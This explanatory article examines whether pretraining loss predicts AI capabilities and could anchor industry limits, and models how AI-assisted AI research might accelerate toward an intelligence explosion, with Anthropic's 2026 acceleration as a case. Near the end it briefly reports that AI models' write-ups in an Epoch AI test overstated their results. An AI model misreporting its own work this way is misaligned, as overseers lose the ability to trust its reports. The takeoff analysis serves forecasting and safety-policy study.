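The last row is at about one bit per token, a value that has no special meaning because OpenAI could change it by dividing the code into tokens differently.

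The threshold Pachocki describes is a point on a smooth curve. As loss gradually falls, models eventually become good enough to solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians. Scoring may make the change look more sudden, because a proof with one wrong step counts as a failure.

A loss threshold helps forecasters only if they know its value beforehand. OpenAI has been able to predict loss for years. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fit to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal code. But the formula does not give the loss at which a model will start to prove theorems.

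Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made this objection within hours. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Matching abilities to loss afterwards is weak evidence that loss determines them. OpenAI's revenue was also at a particular level on the day its models first solved an open problem, but that doesn't make that level a threshold for mathematics.

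Pachocki made his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but he writes that he does not know what the new abilities will be, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Pachocki's more specific expectation that a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027. A list of tasks that models at 0.72 should fail and models at 0.68 should pass would be a much better test.

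### The bend in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, two days after OpenAI released the data. They fitted two joined straight lines to the loss of the released models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

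Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate and in 2.7 years at the slower one.

The first of the two lines covers a period in which loss fell unevenly. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to 0.09 over four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08 of that. Mowshowitz notes that loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss in between. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

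A curve plotted against time can bend like this while the law relating loss to compute stays the same, because its slope also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the savings from better methods. The table shows how fast it would have to grow to produce each of METR's two slopes, starting from a loss of 0.9. The calculation assumes the reducible loss falls as compute^−0.17, which is typical of the estimates for ordinary text.

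| Assumed floor | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 75-fold |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed roughly threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If the loss floor for this code is below about 0.47, that growth is enough to explain the fall in loss since February without any change in the scaling law. The slower fall in the years before is then harder to explain.

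One explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw writes that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated improvements and used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks other explanations should be judged against it and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

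If gw is right, the steep slope should flatten when the backlog runs out. Since GPT-4, loss has fallen by an average of only 0.04 to 0.05 a year. A slope that stayed at 0.156 through several more models would instead suggest research itself had become faster.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. More compute would explain the bend if the 2026 models lay on the line through the earlier ones. If they lay below it, the cause would have to be better algorithms, different training data or a change in the measurement.

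### Code and tokens

Toby Ord raised both of the last two possibilities. OpenAI measured loss only on code, and developers have been training recent models on more code. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it is no better at anything else. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of held-out data.

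Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on the first objection. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, so loss on code was a fair guide to loss in general among these models. This may not hold for OpenAI's models, because their training data may have changed more.

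OpenAI's chart may also not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a piece of code has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 900 tokens and the model predicts the code equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.01. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the curve before 2026 look too flat, but it would not explain a fall in loss among later models that share the new tokenizer.

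Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), and this lowers the loss per token. A model that predicted code exactly as well as GPT-4 but divided it into 20% more tokens would have a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and Ivanov used such a tokenizer-independent measure.

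### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than in earlier years, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable.

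Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best scores rose by roughly 8 points a year before progress sped up in April 2024, so the 15.5-point gap equals about two years of progress at that pace. Lorica makes a similar comparison using the later model o3, which scores 149.

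The match between loss and mathematical ability in Pachocki's data is also less informative because the models that solved open problems had extensive reasoning training as well as low loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 might have solved none of them without that training, and a model with a loss of 0.80 might have solved some with more of it.

The index and the loss also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that growth in the index for OpenAI's models roughly doubled around the introduction of reasoning models in 2024. The models' loss was almost flat then. It began to fall quickly in 2026, but METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in a similar index of its own.

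In a December 5 research note, METR staff offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance in longer reasoning, and improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. At OpenAI, the balance between this kind of progress and progress in pretraining has shifted over time. If reasoning drove most of the gains in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining took over in 2026, the index could rise steadily throughout. Testing models with a small, fixed number of output tokens would help check the hypothesis, since the 2026 acceleration should then be easier to see.

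### How much comes from better algorithms

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Public estimates have typically been too high. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. If training compute had grown fivefold every year from there, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026. Other companies may have trained models that large. Overstating the compute of recent models on a chart makes the returns to compute look lower than they are.

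Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary. Epoch AI's study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold. These estimates partly measure different things. Those based on loss leave out reinforcement learning and capture little of the benefit from better training data, while those based on benchmark scores can include both.

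Researchers also dispute whether a single yearly factor makes sense. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested six improvements separately, including a newer method for adjusting parameters. Together these explained only a small part of the gain Epoch AI had estimated. Much of the rest came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, whose advantage grew with compute. Such a saving changes the exponent of the scaling law as well as the constant in front, which conflicts with Forethought's assumption that better algorithms don't change the exponent. It also means a small laboratory and a large one would measure very different rates of progress over the same years.

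The evidence for this comes from small experiments. Anson Ho, who led Epoch AI's original study, mostly accepts the argument but objects that Gundlach's team trained models with 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. If the savings depend on scale, that relationship might itself change over those five orders of magnitude. Gundlach's team also did not cover the newer methods in models such as DeepSeek-V3, because they set out to explain progress only up to 2023.

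### Ability at a fixed loss

If developers stopped reducing loss, their models would still improve through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Ivanov estimated how quickly. The 19 open-weight models all had reasoning training, came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted the formula

index score = a + b·loss + c·release date,

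where a, b and c are constants and loss is that of the pretrained model before any later training. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

The constant c, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on code, web text or the miscellaneous collection made little difference to the result.

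Nineteen models over 18 months is a small sample, and newer models also tended to have lower loss, so the effects of release date and loss are hard to separate. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Developers under a cap on loss would probably move people and compute into later training, so ability might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. But open-weight developers can improve their models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones, and this would help less if the strongest models stopped improving.

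### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not pass the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Before paying for a full training run, a developer can forecast from small runs whether the model will cross a limit on loss. A limit on loss also accounts for better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on compute does not. If algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of three each year, a fixed compute limit would allow 27 times as much effective compute after three years.

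However, developers could keep improving their methods while they waited at the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, warns that this hidden progress would accumulate, and that the pause would probably end suddenly if a rival stole the methods. He prefers limits on compute. According to Lorica, Anthropic shares the worry about accumulating methods and adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

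A developer could also manipulate its model's loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could be as capable as any other model. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but that a company could easily sabotage its score on a known data set.

Even honest companies would need to measure loss in the same way. With a floor of 0.4 and the exponent used above, a disagreement of 0.01 at a loss of 0.70 corresponds to about 20% more or less compute. A 20% difference in the number of tokens that two tokenizers produce from the same text would shift the measured loss by more than 0.1. When Davidmanheim complained, OpenAI researchers replied that they had not made a detailed proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. The companies would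 also need shared test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's internal code would be awkward for its competitors to use.

Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss could "at most halve" the pace of progress, but the study's interval for the reduction runs from 25% to 65%. At 6.9 points a year, models held at one level of loss would gain about 14 points in two years, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. A limit meant to hold ability constant would therefore have to make developers stop at a higher loss each year, or the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover what models learn after pretraining.

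## AI that speeds up AI research: when progress feeds on itself

AI companies now use their own models to write research code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas to test. If better models speed up this research, they help produce the next generation of models sooner. *Technical primer*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, November 2026), reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a version of this loop that needs no human help. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

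The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but not to speed up. If each improvement were twice as hard to find as the last and made the machine only 10% better at finding the next, progress would soon become very slow.

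In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the claim as a question about returns, asking whether a system that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough to make a larger improvement next time. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, so the proposed threshold is a critical mass, like the one in a telephone network.

### The feedback model

A formula that economists use for research in general makes the question precise. Let S be software quality, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given amount of hardware, and let E be research effort. Then

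growth rate of S = E^λ·S^(−β).

The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, E rises with S, because software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same hardware. Replacing E with S gives a growth rate of S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because more research gets done, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

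Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so r is 2. Each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.19 times as fast. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10 and the third takes 8.5. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.5, and the second and third doublings take 17 and 24 months. The table keeps λ at 0.5 and varies β.

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
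| 2 | 6 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 years |
| 1.11 | 10.4 months | 8.8 months | 8.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.91 | 13.8 months | 16.4 months | 11.7 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 22.6 years | 75 years |

Every quantity in this model changes smoothly, and the early doubling times just above and just below r = 1 are similar. The first three doublings take 35 months when r is 1.11 and 37 months when r is 0.91. The threshold becomes visible only in the long run, as progress keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and keeps slowing down if r is below 1. A forecaster could easily watch several doublings without learning which side of the threshold AI research was on.

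Neither long-run result should be taken literally. With r at 2, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into 6.3 years. Before then, software would approach a limit on its efficiency, or another input would run short. With r at 0.5, progress never stops, but S eventually grows only in proportion to the square of time.

The loop also matters little until AI does a large share of the research. Doubling AI's productivity adds 1% to the total effort if AI supplies 1% of it, and 90% if AI supplies 90%. Even then, tasks that only people can do may hold back progress. If a project used to take 100 days, people must still do 10 days of the work, and the steps can't overlap, then AI can make the project at most ten times faster.

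### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured β in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

The chip figures imply a high r, although people often cite these results as evidence against an intelligence explosion. When growth is steady, r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r was about 5. The paper's estimates for the whole economy imply an r of about 0.3.

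Chip progress did not explode, because faster chips did only a little of the research needed to design the next ones. Most of the extra research effort came from hiring people. A high r makes progress accelerate only if the improved product can do the research.

For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought gave a central estimate of 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both acceleration and slowdown. They thought fully automated AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Earlier estimates by researchers at Epoch AI also fell on both sides of 1, at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision.

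The range is wide partly because research effort is hard to measure. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, software efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. If research effort doubled each year, r would be 1.6, and if it quadrupled, r would be 0.8. An estimate based on the number of researchers may therefore differ greatly from one that also counts the compute they use.

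### Experiments need compute

AI researchers must test their ideas, often by training models, so a laboratory with ten times the labor and the same number of chips may not make ten times the progress. How much it gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. The table shows the pace of research when labor increases and compute stays the same, assuming both start out equally important.

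| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is below 1, the loop would stall until the laboratory got more chips, however many AI researchers it ran.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute equally, they got 2.58, which would make labor a good substitute for compute. When they adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, but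 the result suggests that labor could hardly replace compute.

The disagreement is mainly about whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. If they do, better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments each year. If researchers must test at close to full scale, each experiment needs more compute as the leading models grow. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that automated researchers could work around much of the compute shortage, for example by running smaller experiments and making each one more efficient. But differences that matter only at one scale have misled researchers before, as when details of small models distorted Kaplan's advice on how to divide a compute budget.

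Many forecasters use an elasticity of 1 as a compromise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, according to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Under this formula, an r measured while labor and compute were growing together overstates the feedback from labor alone. For example, an r of 1.5 would fall to about 0.83 if compute stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden's estimate assumes fixed hardware, so it already depends on a judgment about how far labor can replace compute.

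### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for strong returns to intelligence. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that fairly modest improvements in a brain can bring enormous gains in ability. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have stopped enlarging them if the benefits were diminishing sharply. But they kept growing, perhaps because better mental "software" made extra brain tissue more valuable.

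The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this reading in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for making technology. Once technology began to matter for our ancestors' survival, evolution could quickly improve their ability to make it because many easy improvements remained. AI developers work on useful abilities from the start and make the easy improvements as they find them, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow more continuously.

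If Yudkowsky is right, research effort may rise faster than software quality near the human level, so acceleration would require a lower r. If doubling S quadrupled the effective effort, for example, an r just over 0.5 would be enough. But nobody has measured an ape's research ability, so we can't use the comparison with humans to estimate the size of this effect.

Culture also complicates the comparison. For most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people had stone tools and no writing. Much of the later gain came from accumulating knowledge, which may have had its own critical mass, reached when each generation passed on more than it lost. That would be a threshold in communication rather than in individual intelligence. Language models have already learned much of that knowledge from human writing.

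### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The most detailed measurement of AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

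The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. With public models alone, the scores could look like a single jump in the spring followed by progress at the old rate.

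Progress can accelerate this much without AI doing research. The 90% speed-up that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 roughly coincided with the shift to reasoning models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Tadepalli disagrees about AI's share of the acceleration, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. METR's point about training compute does not rule this out. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labor alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labor and compute makes it four times as fast. Allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli infers the growth in research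 compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument would be much stronger with the company's actual figures. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends partly on the supply of chips, which better software cannot increase directly.

### From a doubled pace to r

Researchers must be working much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, because progress also comes from training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If better methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds.

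Better methods also depend on experimental compute, not just labor. If the two are equally important, the pace of improvement rises as the square root of labor, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labor. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models.

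Such reports may be too optimistic. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, reports that Anthropic's researchers put their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Greenblatt thought 1.6-fold was more realistic, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd was also skeptical, because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Yet the skeptics' forecasts for the year now look too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

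These figures measure speed, which is not enough to determine r. If labor did increase 12-fold and made methods improve 2.5 times as fast, with no change in compute, λ would be about 0.37, and the loop would accelerate only if β were below 0.37. To estimate β, researchers would need to measure how quickly progress slows when effort stays constant, or how much effort has to grow to sustain the new pace. Cotra's article warns that if the acceleration compounds, which amounts to assuming that r is above 1, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

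One of METR's findings bears more directly on r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be essential for calculating r. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

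### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The policy applies if the company observes such a doubling or expects one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written in a document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's future progress and the second concerns a single model.

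This threshold is better described as a bar than as a critical mass, because research does not begin to work differently when the acceleration rises from just under twofold to twofold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, and METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

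Progress can also double when r is below 1. If λ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in labor doubles the pace at first, even if β is so large that the gain soon fades. But the policy also requires that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration, which is closer to a test of whether r is above 1. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The material it redacted from METR's report included its forecasts for future models.

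A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the trend could respond too late. Relying on expectations lets the company act earlier, but other people can check a past trend more easily than a private forecast.

### Tests of research ability

Measurements of a whole company mix AI's contribution with the effects of hiring, compute and other changes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) isolates the research skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems. The tested model designs each experiment, and a separate coding agent carries it out. Every model uses the same coding agent. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours in total. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each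 problem as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less than half the experimental compute, making it 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

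The final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Both results can be true if scores rise only slowly with compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points. A model that scores 3 points more with the same compute has then doubled its efficiency, so a small improvement in results can look like a large saving in compute. The faster trend is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden gain in research ability than it first appears.

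TasteVal is relevant to r because a researcher who chooses experiments better gets more from the same chips, which eases the compute bottleneck. If that skill keeps improving, limited compute will slow the feedback loop less than we would expect from a fixed elasticity. But the benchmark uses the same problems for every model, so it cannot measure how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find.

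It also gives the model a problem to solve, and finding a promising new method may be harder. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

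This test concerns how much of the research AI can do, which determines whether the loop can run without people. The test used only one human invention, and a laboratory could give its models far more compute and many more attempts. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions might come soon.
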